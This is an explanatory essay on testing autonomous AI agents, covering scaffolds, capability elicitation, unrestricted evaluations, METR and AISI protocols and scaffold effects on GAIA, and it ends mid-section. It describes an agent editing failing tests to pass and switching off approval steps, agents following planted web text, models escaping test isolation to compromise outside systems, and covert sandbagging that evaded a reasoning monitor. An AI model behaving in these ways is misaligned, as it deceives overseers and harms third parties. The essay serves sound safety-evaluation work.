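# Testing the limits of autonomous AI agents and setting the limits of their safe use

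## What are an agent scaffold, capability elicitation and a deployment envelope?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps on a computer. It opens files, runs programs or searches the web, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, describes agents that developers have built for research, programming, customer service and other work.

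People test agents for two different reasons. A company that plans to use an agent on its customer records wants to know how it behaves under the restrictions that will apply there. A government worried about computer attacks wants to know the most the same agent could do for someone who had removed those restrictions. The two kinds of test can produce very different results for the same model, and a reader who confuses them will draw the wrong conclusion from either.

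### From a model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, stresses that a model by itself keeps nothing from one call to the next and stops after one answer. The model can write a request to run a command, but the agent scaffold has to run it. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

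The scaffold runs the model in a loop. It first sends the model a text containing the task, standing instructions and a list of tools, which are operations the scaffold can perform on request, such as opening a file. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The scaffold performs the operation, adds the output to the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model replies that the task is done or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or steps. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does not count a system without this loop as an agent, because only the loop allows a system to try something, detect the failure and try something else.

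An agent's short-term memory is the text accumulated during the current run. For long-term memory, the scaffold saves notes outside the model and adds them back to the text in a later run. The scaffold also holds the permissions, which are rules that determine whether it carries out a model's request immediately, waits for a person's approval or refuses. The same request from the same model can therefore be carried out in one scaffold and refused in another.

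Many writers say "harness" where others say "scaffold". One Hugging Face author spent a machine-learning conference in 2026 asking what the difference was and got many conflicting explanations. Some engineers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that runs the loop. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, argue that the two are not separate in practice, because the running program keeps rebuilding the instructions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness as the scaffold surrounding the model. The distinction rarely matters for testing, so "scaffold" can cover both.

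A test score measures a model and its scaffold together. Gertler and colleagues cite a programming benchmark on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one scaffold and 12% in another. With 50 tasks, that is the difference between one success and six, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

### One repair job, two configurations

Suppose a small lending library has a program that works out when books are due back and what members owe for late ones. The program comes with forty tests, each of which runs it on a known case and compares its answer with the right one. Three of the tests fail, so the librarian tells an agent to make the tests pass.

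In the first configuration, the agent works on a copy of the program, on a computer with no internet connection, and the scaffold shows the librarian each command and waits for approval before running it. The model proposes a command to run the tests, and the output shows that two of the failures involve loans running past 29 February. With approval, it then opens the file that handles dates. The file gives every February 28 days, so the model proposes a correction. The librarian reads and approves it, and two of the three tests now pass. The third still fails because the program depends on a free package of code by another programmer, and the copy on this machine is too old. The agent cannot download a newer version without an internet connection, so it reports the cause and stops, after eleven approvals.

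In the second configuration the model and the instruction are the same, but the agent runs unattended. It has a shell, which lets it type commands directly to the computer and do nearly everything the librarian's own account can do. It also has internet access and the passwords saved on the machine, including the one for the library's live website. The agent corrects February as before. Then it finds the newer package, reads the notes, installs it, adjusts two lines that the new version breaks, and runs all forty tests again. They pass, and it puts the repaired program on the website. When the librarian comes back from lunch, the job is finished, including the repair and the publication, which the agent had no means of completing in the first configuration.

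The same lunch could have gone worse. The agent might have installed a stranger's package with almost the right name. The model might have followed text planted on a web page to steer agents, as though the librarian had written it. While checking the fines, the agent might have run the program on the real membership list and sent two hundred people a demand for money. Or it might have deleted an old-looking folder that was the only backup. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance on a popular open-source agent from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, describes a similar case. Someone tells the agent to "clean up the folder", and the tester checks that it shows a preview and waits for approval before it deletes anything.

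In either configuration, the agent can make the mistake of leaving the program as it is and changing the failing test so that the wrong answer counts as right. All forty tests then pass. In the first configuration, the librarian sees this edit before it takes effect, which helps only if the librarian is still reading the requests by the eleventh one. In the second, nobody sees it. Gertler and colleagues imagine a longer series of changes, in which an agent edits a test to accept incomplete output, then gives a new tool the power to change files, then switches off the approval step for that tool. None of these changes need look like a loss of control on its own.

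The first configuration also has a drawback. After a year of running an agent in production, Microsoft found that if every meaningful action needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". IMDA recommends something in between, with automatic approval for low-risk steps and a human decision before anything costly or irreversible.

### What the agent can do, tends to do and may do

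The librarian might want to know the most this agent can do. The first configuration is poor evidence of that, because the agent made only two of the three repairs for lack of an internet connection. In the second configuration it made all three. That result is still a lower bound, since the same model might have done more on a harder job with clearer instructions or more time.

Capability elicitation is the deliberate effort to bring out the best performance a model can reach, using prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, or having copies of the model criticise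 one another. It also cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power would have.

The difference between a measured score and what the same model could score with better elicitation is the elicitation gap. Nobody can read it off directly, because nobody has the perfect score to compare with. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems work on their own, offered a practical check in an example protocol of 2024: could another team quickly and predictably improve the result? If so, the elicitation was too weak. Errors run the other way too. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government evaluators, warns against overfitting, which means tuning the set-up so closely to particular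 test tasks that the score no longer holds for others. (The guide notes that the American standards body NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation".)

An agent's tendency to tamper with tests is separate from its capability, and one good run is almost no evidence about it. The librarian would have to set the job fifty times and count how often the agent tampered. Researchers call such a tendency a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the standard model, more capability always raises the chance of success, whereas too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. It gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second is best. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an over-cautious one takes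 the certain $10, even if both can do the arithmetic. For the librarian, the two extremes are an agent that never asks before deleting and one that asks about everything and finishes nothing.

In tests on six families of models, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. They deliberately raised or lowered the models' propensities and used easy questions, so the result shows that propensities can matter independently of capability, but it shows less about how often they decide the outcome of ordinary work. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general capability and their safety-related propensities. On that evidence, a librarian who switches to a more capable model has little reason to expect it to behave better.

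Test results alone can't settle whether to give the agent the passwords. The decision also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and who would have to live with it. A library with good backups might accept an agent that a hospital should reject, even if both had seen the same results. For this reason, METR's protocol separates measuring capability from deciding what to do about it. The measurement comes first, and getting from a score to a decision requires further inputs, including a judgement of how much risk is tolerable. Businesses seem to find the decision harder than the measurement. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) reports that the organisations the Forum worked with understood what an agent could do but struggled to define what it should have authority to do.

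A deployment envelope is an answer to that question. It is the set of permissions, tools, safeguards and supervision within which people judge the use of an agent acceptably safe. For the library, it might be a copy of the program, read-only internet access, no passwords, and a librarian who reviews the changes before they go live. The term is descriptive rather than standard, and there is no agreed test for whether a given use falls inside an envelope. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "deployment environment" (the use and setting in which a system operates) and "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting), but not "deployment envelope". Gertler and colleagues use "envelope" to mean the scaffold itself.

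A deployment envelope covers one model in one scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) argues that safety properties may not carry over from one configuration to another, so safe behavior in the librarian's first configuration is weak evidence that the second will be safe.

### The vocabulary of tests

Safeguards are measures that a developer adds to a released model to block harmful use. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a program that screens what users type and what the model returns. An unrestricted test is an evaluation that runs with some safeguards removed, or with wider permissions than ordinary users get, mainly so that testers do not mistake a refusal for an inability. Such tests normally keep some limits, so "unrestricted" is a matter of degree.

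One of those limits is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. Gertler and colleagues distinguish sandboxes from permissions by how they fail. If an agent destroys files inside its own workspace, its permissions have failed even though the sandbox is intact. Once an agent escapes the sandbox, a list of approvals no longer contains it, however carefully the list was written.

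Scope is the set of systems an evaluation permits the agent to touch and the actions it permits the agent to take. A sandbox blocks access, but scope is only a rule, so an agent may still be able to reach a system that is out of scope. This happens if the librarian tells the agent to leave the website alone but leaves the password on the machine. The distinction mattered in practice in July 2026, when, according to OpenAI, its models got past isolation controls during internal security tests and compromised systems belonging to others.

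Security testers mostly use two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent must find a hidden piece of data on a practice system, which gives a clear pass or fail on a fairly narrow skill. A cyber range is a whole simulated network, where the agent may have to find its own way from one machine to the next. Irregular, an Israeli company that specialises in testing the security of AI systems, describes a related shift in its own work in *A Frontier Fortnight*. It moved away from single tasks with the weak spot already marked and towards longer scenarios, because recent models were starting to exhaust the older tests. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that Irregular was involved in the Anthropic and OpenAI evaluations that exposed weaknesses in how the field tests its most advanced models.

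For work in general, a common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours, though the agent itself may take ten minutes or all night. A user report is someone's account of what an agent did when they used it outside a designed experiment. One example is the librarian's message to a colleague about the program that repaired itself over lunch. Such a report may be accurate, but it doesn't show how often similar attempts failed.

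The laboratories that build the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of the testing themselves. Their teams can work with a model before its release and with its safeguards off, but the laboratories have a commercial interest in the result. Outside evaluators provide a partial check, though they often depend on the same laboratories for access.

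## Why do evaluators test agents with fewer restrictions than the public gets?

A developer can defend releasing a model by arguing that it isn't able to do serious harm. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call this an inability argument. The developer could instead argue that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on filters working, but it fails if the test missed an ability the model had. The model may have refused the task during the test, or a weak scaffold may have left it without the right tools, and someone else may get it to do the task after release.

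Refusals can hide a lot. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of 60 multiple-choice questions on the unwritten know-how of biological laboratory work. OpenAI uses the experts' consensus score, 80%, as its warning level. Astra scored 63.33%, well below it. But Astra had declined to answer many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%. On 60 questions, that is the difference between 38 correct answers and 54. The higher figure is deliberately pessimistic, since a model that declines a question may not know the answer. Still, Astra got 38 right out of the 44 it did answer, or 86%, which is already above the warning level. (SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its scores,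 which amounts to the same calculation.)

METR made the general case in its example protocol of March 2024, when GPT-4 was still the obvious model to compare against. It gave three reasons for measuring what a model could do with some improvement, and not only what it does as it stands:

- Other people may modify the model. The developer might publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or a thief might steal them, or an employee might alter them.
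- Even if the weights stay safe, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools can achieve, and a widely released model will have many users trying.
- An outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has tuned the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. Active elicitation makes that trick harder.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet used them to run a full evaluation. This caveat applies more to the method than to the reasons for testing agents with fewer restrictions, which evaluators were still giving in 2026. METR also treated an ethical refusal as a problem to fix before scoring, because a small amount of further training would probably remove it.

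### What evaluators switch off

In the summer of 2026, AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to explain why they had been testing agents without the usual classifiers, because agents in such tests had acted against real organisations. They gave very similar reasons. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the institute disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access to find the models' maximum capability, under conditions like those a capable human attacker would have. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the goal is to measure "what the underlying model can do", and adds that this is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it tested without production classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". In an August post, OpenAI (2026) distinguished this from how its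 models ordinarily behave in public products.

Evaluators can loosen the restrictions by different amounts. Classifiers sit outside the model, so switching them off leaves the model's own training intact. The models in Anthropic's three incidents had no classifiers or misuse monitoring, but they kept their safety training and could still refuse. OpenAI's models also ran with reduced refusals. Developers can go further and test a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. OpenAI reports helpful-only scores for some of the biological tasks it trained Astra to decline.

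Removing the refusals sometimes changed the scores very little. On one task, predicting how small changes to a protein affect its function, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model 0.35, against a warning level of 0.60. On another prediction task, the scores were 0.42 and 0.45, against a warning level of 0.75. If refusals had been hiding a strong ability, the helpful-only model should have done much better, so the low scores on these tasks probably reflect a real limit, at least with the prompts and tools OpenAI used.

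### What the results decide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sorts models into capability levels. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It therefore tightened its security controls and paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet them.

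OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded more firmly that Astra did meet the threshold. By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities at first. The inconclusive result in August therefore had much the same practical effect as a positive one. This puts the burden of proof on anyone claiming that a model lacks a capability, in line with the argument for unrestricted testing.

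Anthropic uses its test results to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be. In 2026, it released what was then its most capable model in two forms: Fable 5 for general use, with added safeguards in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic found Sonnet 5 significantly weaker than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks and gave it safeguards similar to those on two older models. Opus 5, whose measured cyber capabilities were better than its predecessor's but short of Mythos 5's, got the same safeguards as Fable 5, with one change.

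Evaluators can't tell whether a model needs classifiers by testing it with the classifiers on. If the classifiers worked, the score would be low, which would suggest that the model didn't need them, whether or not it did.

### Does the effort match the attacker?

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines how evaluators get from a test score to a claim about danger. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how high the model will score on some measure of harm in a particular setting, such as the number of backdoors it inserts into a company's code each month. To avoid waiting for the harm to happen, evaluators build a similar but safer task, push the model to do as well as it can, and extrapolate from the result.

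Evaluators can push a model to its limits for two purposes. One is human-bounding elicitation, which aims to get at least as much out of the model as a human adversary could. A team of testers, known as a red team, plays the attackers. The bound holds only if the red team is at least as capable as the attackers.

That comparison is mostly about labour and skill. In Redwood Research's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the likely pool of lone terrorists, and each member is probably more skilled. The same team couldn't match everyone who works on open-source AI, but it can read what they publish and repeat its tests as methods improve. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's secure servers. If someone has already copied the weights, a later test may reveal the danger, but the developer can't recall the model.

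Even simple repetition can disprove a claim that an agent is unable to do a task. Suppose an agent fails a task in all 50 attempts, each with the same independent chance of success. A true success rate of nearly 6% would produce such a run of failures about one time in twenty. Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who tries 200 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attacker uses the same scaffold as the evaluators and has learned nothing since the test.

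Whether a model fails a hard test also depends on the test, so one failure doesn't establish the limit of what the model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in a suite built on real systems, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, labelled "Elite". In OpenAI's own expert-led assessments, however, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks, and OpenAI placed the model at the Critical level. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different, but the Elite result alone would have been a poor basis for reassurance.

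### What companies promise about elicitation

If the effort has to match the likely attackers, a developer should state which attackers it has in mind and how much effort it will make. The natural place to do so is its safety framework, the company's written policy on severe risks. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether the company justified its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match realistic attackers.

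| What the framework covers | Highest scores | Rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches likely attackers | OpenAI 90%; Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five companies scored 0% |
| How later improvements to a model affect its assessment | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Changes in outside risk, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%; Meta 25% | Ten scored 10% or less |

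OpenAI received its 90% for describing several elicitation strategies in some detail. Anthropic and Microsoft acknowledged that their testing should match realistic attackers and listed some methods, but gave no quantities. So an outsider could not tell from either policy whether a red team had spent a week or a year, or how large a budget it assumed an attacker would have. Stelling and colleagues also found that most of the frameworks tracked what models could do, but not whether attackers were becoming more skilled or elicitation was getting cheaper. Either change could make an old test result too reassuring, even if the model stayed the same.

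Microsoft promised to repeat its evaluations at least every six months, partly to account for better fine-tuning and tools. But seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for committing to any regular schedule.

These percentages measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its policy requires. The scores also involve judgement, and some are already out of date. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the most significant rewrite yet of Anthropic's policy, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, so the 75% applies to an older version. The wording of such policies matters more than it used to, because under a Californian law a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise that contains no quantities is hard to violate.

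### Was the model trying?

Redwood Research's other category, generalization-bounding elicitation, addresses the risk that some input in ordinary use, with no attacker involved, unlocks behaviour that never appeared in the test. This could happen, for example, if a model sandbags, meaning it deliberately performs worse in an evaluation than it could. Evaluators therefore need a version of the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might after release.

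Turning off the classifiers helps a lot with human-bounding elicitation but does almost nothing about sandbagging, because a sandbagging model chooses to give a bad answer. Even a large red team with plenty of time and every filter disabled could record a failure that was deliberate.

A helpful-only model solves part of the problem. If a model holds back on harmful tasks in general, this will probably show up during helpful-only training, which can remove the behavior. A model that underperforms on only a few strategically important tasks is harder to correct, since those tasks may never come up in training. Evaluators can train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. But suppose they train on five tasks and test on five others, one of which is to collude with another AI system. If the model does badly at collusion, it may be unable to collude, or it may have held back on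 that task alone, which its training did nothing to discourage.

Training can also miss abilities for more ordinary reasons. A model trained on human demonstrations may learn a method that suits it badly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. An agent that learned to imitate the experts might well have done worse. Human graders also can't reward a better method if they don't recognise that it is better.

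Redwood Research argues that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, its odd pattern of scores may give it away, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training is likely to correct it. The piece also judged that models at the time were probably not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. That judgement now looks outdated. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly.

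Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, so the experiment is not evidence that it sandbags on its own initiative. But the experiment does make it less reassuring when evaluators report no sign of sandbagging, because they can no longer assume they would usually catch a model that tried to hide it.

### "Nobody will deploy the tested system"

AISI notes that the model configurations it tested are not commercially available. A critic can fairly ask why anyone should worry about them if the public only ever uses the models with classifiers, since scores obtained without classifiers describe a product people will never have.

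Some users also get a less restricted version, so the question's premise is partly wrong. Trusted partners received Mythos 5 with relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme gives selected security defenders wider access, and the Astra results OpenAI published before the release reflect that access, not the default product.

The safeguards have to prevent misuse by everyone else. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers back up these refusals, but to decide how strong such further layers should be, a developer needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past them. The developer also runs the model on its own computers before any public release, and anyone who stole the weights would run the model without the classifiers.

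Some evidence suggests that unrestricted tests predict what models can do to real systems. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, a writer at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that their ability to do so should not have been surprising. Several independent benchmarks and expert assessments had already pointed to it, although the exact details would have been hard to predict. This argument is weaker evidence than a forecast because it was made after the event. The models were also running with reduced safeguards, so the incident supports the link between test scores and real capability but doesn't show that the public product would do the same.

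### "No amount of effort proves a maximum"

Evaluators accept this objection. OpenAI describes its results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities". But a test can also overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training data, so the company built another test from 20 flaws that became public more recently.

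In 2024, METR asked evaluators to declare, without having to prove it, that another team couldn't easily elicit much better performance from the agent, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. Ideally, another team then tries to get better results, and the evaluators compare their projections with what agents later do. Because such a declaration can be shown to be false, it is more useful than a general assurance that the testing was thorough. Redwood Research also accepts that elicitation may miss some abilities, provided the safety margin allows for them.

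The margin may have to be wide, because better elicitation produced such large gains in the research that AISI cites. A cautious developer could avoid estimating the margin by treating a model as dangerous whenever it can't rule the danger out, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This is sensible for a model close to a threshold. But if developers applied the rule to every model, the threshold would no longer distinguish between models, and developers would need another basis for deciding which ones to restrict.

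Researchers can also test the elicitation method itself by training a model to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password, then checking whether evaluators without the password can recover the skill. Success in several varied cases is a reason to trust the method on a real model. But the researchers designed the concealment themselves, and the method might not work on a model that learned to underperform in some other way. They also know what score would count as full recovery because they have seen the model use the skill, and they have no such score for an ability that nobody has observed.

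## How do evaluators search for an agent's limit, and how much does the scaffold matter?

An evaluator can always try one more prompt or tool, so a search for an agent's limit needs a rule for when to stop. Under METR's example protocol of March 2024, the evaluator puts in a moderate amount of work and then looks at why the agent still fails. The evaluator may treat a failure that looks easy to fix as fixed, but counts a failure with no obvious fix against the agent. The score should then represent what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, which may be more than the evaluator has seen it do.

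### METR's procedure

In the first step, basic elicitation, the evaluator trains the model at least enough to follow instructions and use tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the output, and manage a job too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or the scaffold, the evaluator should use whichever performs best.

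The tasks come in two sets, a development set and a test set. On the development set, the evaluator may read every failed run, find the most important causes, change the prompts, the scaffold or the training, and try again. The evaluator can stop after dealing with all the easily fixable failures and every other major type. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important causes is enough. The agent then attempts the test set, and the reported score comes from those tasks alone to guard against overfitting.

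METR sorts the failures that remain on the test set into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions; the model stops to wait for an approval that nobody will give | Fixes the fault and reruns the task, patches it and carries on, or counts the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea; it loses track of something it read earlier | Tries to improve it on the development set, then leaves any failure on the test set as a failure |
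| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Either treats it as spurious, or works on it during development and accepts what remains |

The score depends most on which failures evaluators count as spurious and which as real. METR counts a failure as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could notice the mistake and correct it. A spurious failure should also recur, mostly in the same direction. If a model always assumes its tasks are easier than they are, a little training might fix the habit. If it errs in both directions, the problem is more likely to be its judgement.

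"Spurious" here means irrelevant to capability, not undesirable. The librarian's agent waited for approval before every command, and that was the main protection in the first configuration. In a capability test, the evaluator treats the same waiting as a fault to remove.

METR also lists red flags in evaluation results. If an agent's scores on one task vary widely, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 over six attempts, the task may have two plausible readings, or something may be crashing. Poor results on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation, while a few successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. If the agent does much better on the development set than on the test set, the evaluator has probably overfitted. A drop in score after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs is also suspicious, because the only purpose of doing so is to correct for underperformance.

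At the end, the evaluator reads every test run that scored below full marks, records the reason, explains any red flags and makes the declarations about further improvement described earlier. An outsider can check the classification of failures against the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. METR's caveat that its procedure was informed guesswork applies above all to this classification. METR had no experiment to show that the three kinds of failure are distinct, or that spurious failures can be fixed, as the procedure assumes.

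### Twenty runs and two scores

In a hypothetical evaluation, an agent gets one attempt at each of 20 test tasks and completes 8. Five of the 12 failures are spurious, because the scaffold cut off the instructions in three runs and the model stopped to wait for a person in two. In the other seven, the agent had everything it needed and got the task wrong.

The agent as it ran, bugs included, scored 8 out of 20, or 40%. METR allows evaluators to count the 5 spurious failures as successes, which gives an estimated score of 13 out of 20, or 65%, for a repaired agent.

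The 65% estimate is generous because it assumes that the repaired agent would complete all five tasks. In the 15 runs without a spurious fault, it succeeded 8 times, or 53%. At that rate it would complete two or three of the five, leaving the overall rate at about 53%. An evaluator with enough time could repair the faults and rerun the tasks to find out. Counting the five runs as successes is quicker but may overestimate the agent, which is the safer error when looking for dangerous abilities but the worse one for a company deciding whether to buy it.

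Each run counts for five percentage points, so if a reviewer moves the two cases of waiting from "spurious" to "real", the higher score falls to 55%. Chance matters too, since with 20 runs the usual 95% interval around a score of 40% extends from about 22% to 61%. More tasks would narrow that interval, but the evaluator would still have to decide how to treat the spurious failures.

Evaluators can't do any of this sorting from a pass rate alone. One reason, according to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025), is that agent tests depend on a lot of other software, which leaves plenty of room for bugs. Models with similar pass rates may also behave quite differently while working on a task. For example, one may be more prone to misreport its progress.

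### AISI's checklist

AISI's elicitation protocol, published in July 2025, reads like a guide to running an experiment. Researchers set a baseline, choose a type of analysis, run a small pilot and guard against data leakage, which happens when test material gets into the development work. They also report the techniques that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

Both documents deal with obvious faults. AISI wants researchers to detect and fix "egregious failures", which sound much like METR's spurious failures. But METR's procedure produces a score for someone who has to judge a risk, so it needs a rule for crediting runs that failed. AISI wanted to make experiments comparable across its own teams, because elicitation methods were inconsistent and often transferred poorly from one model or task to another. The baseline is essential for this, because researchers can't tell from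 a score of 65% whether a new prompt helped unless someone has also run the old one.

A July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using two to five items for open-ended exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no item in more than one set. It calls tuning on the items used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. The guide deals mainly with automatic tests of models and leaves problems specific to agents to other documents, though it says that many of its practices carry over. The split has an obvious drawback for agents, whose tasks can be long and expensive. With 100 tasks, only 20 to 30 are left for the score, so the uncertainty is nearly as large as in the 20-run example.

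### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Both METR and AISI want evaluators to use a good scaffold. Measuring how much the choice changes a score requires running the same models on the same tasks in several scaffolds. Starace (2026) did this with five models in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and published the predictions in advance. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require them to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. The study used 53 questions from GAIA's easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

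The first scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the second, the same model plays three roles: a planner proposes steps, an actor carries them out, and a rater accepts the answer or sends it back. The third has the model write a complete plan without any tools, then starts afresh and follows the plan. These were the results on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a known software fault had ended:

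| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan first, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On the easier questions the three Claude models fitted this prediction, with gaps between scaffolds of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where the gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the largest of all. A poor scaffold may hold back a stronger model more, or the easier questions may have left Opus little room to improve, since it scored above 80% in every scaffold. Starace's data can't separate these explanations. Capability alone doesn't explain the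 gaps in any case, because GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions.

One of the study's several defects is that the scaffolds didn't all have the same tools, so Opus's 28-point difference reflects both the loop and the tools. ReAct ran in its standard form for GAIA, with a web browser and no text editor, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and an editor. Between those two, Opus's scores differed by about 1 point, Haiku's by 26, and Gemini's by 11 in the opposite direction from Haiku's. The way a scaffold organises the work can therefore matter a great deal, but the best evidence for this is the Haiku and Gemini results rather than the headline result for Opus.

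Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, and all the unfinished ones used Claude models. Most were lost because Anthropic's service had begun to return an error code that the test software didn't recognise. The fault affected the two more structured scaffolds. If those runs count as wrong answers, Opus's best score falls from 84% to 70% and the gap halves to 14 points.

This real study has the same problem as the 20-run example. The 14 points are probably too low, because the runs ended for a reason unrelated to ability. But the 28 may be too high. The error occurred after the scaffold had dropped older material to save space, which suggests that the runs were long and perhaps that the questions were difficult. Leaving out difficult questions would make the scaffolds that lost them look better than they are.

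Finally, Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. The original plan was to leave it on, but its cost proved unpredictable in pilot runs. Although reasoning was off for every scaffold, a separate planning step might partly replace the reasoning a model would otherwise do itself, and the step's benefit could be smaller with reasoning on.

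### Claude Code and Codex against simpler loops

METR mostly uses two general scaffolds of its own. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial programming agents that their makers have tuned for their own models, so many people expect them to get more out of those models than METR's scaffolds do. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from these two products, and complains that METR doesn't test them. A reply from METR's side, in the discussion of the post, pointed out that METR had tested them.

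In February 2026, METR published a comparison of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then takes the highest-rated action. Preliminary tests had suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial product with whichever of its own two scaffolds seemed stronger for that model.

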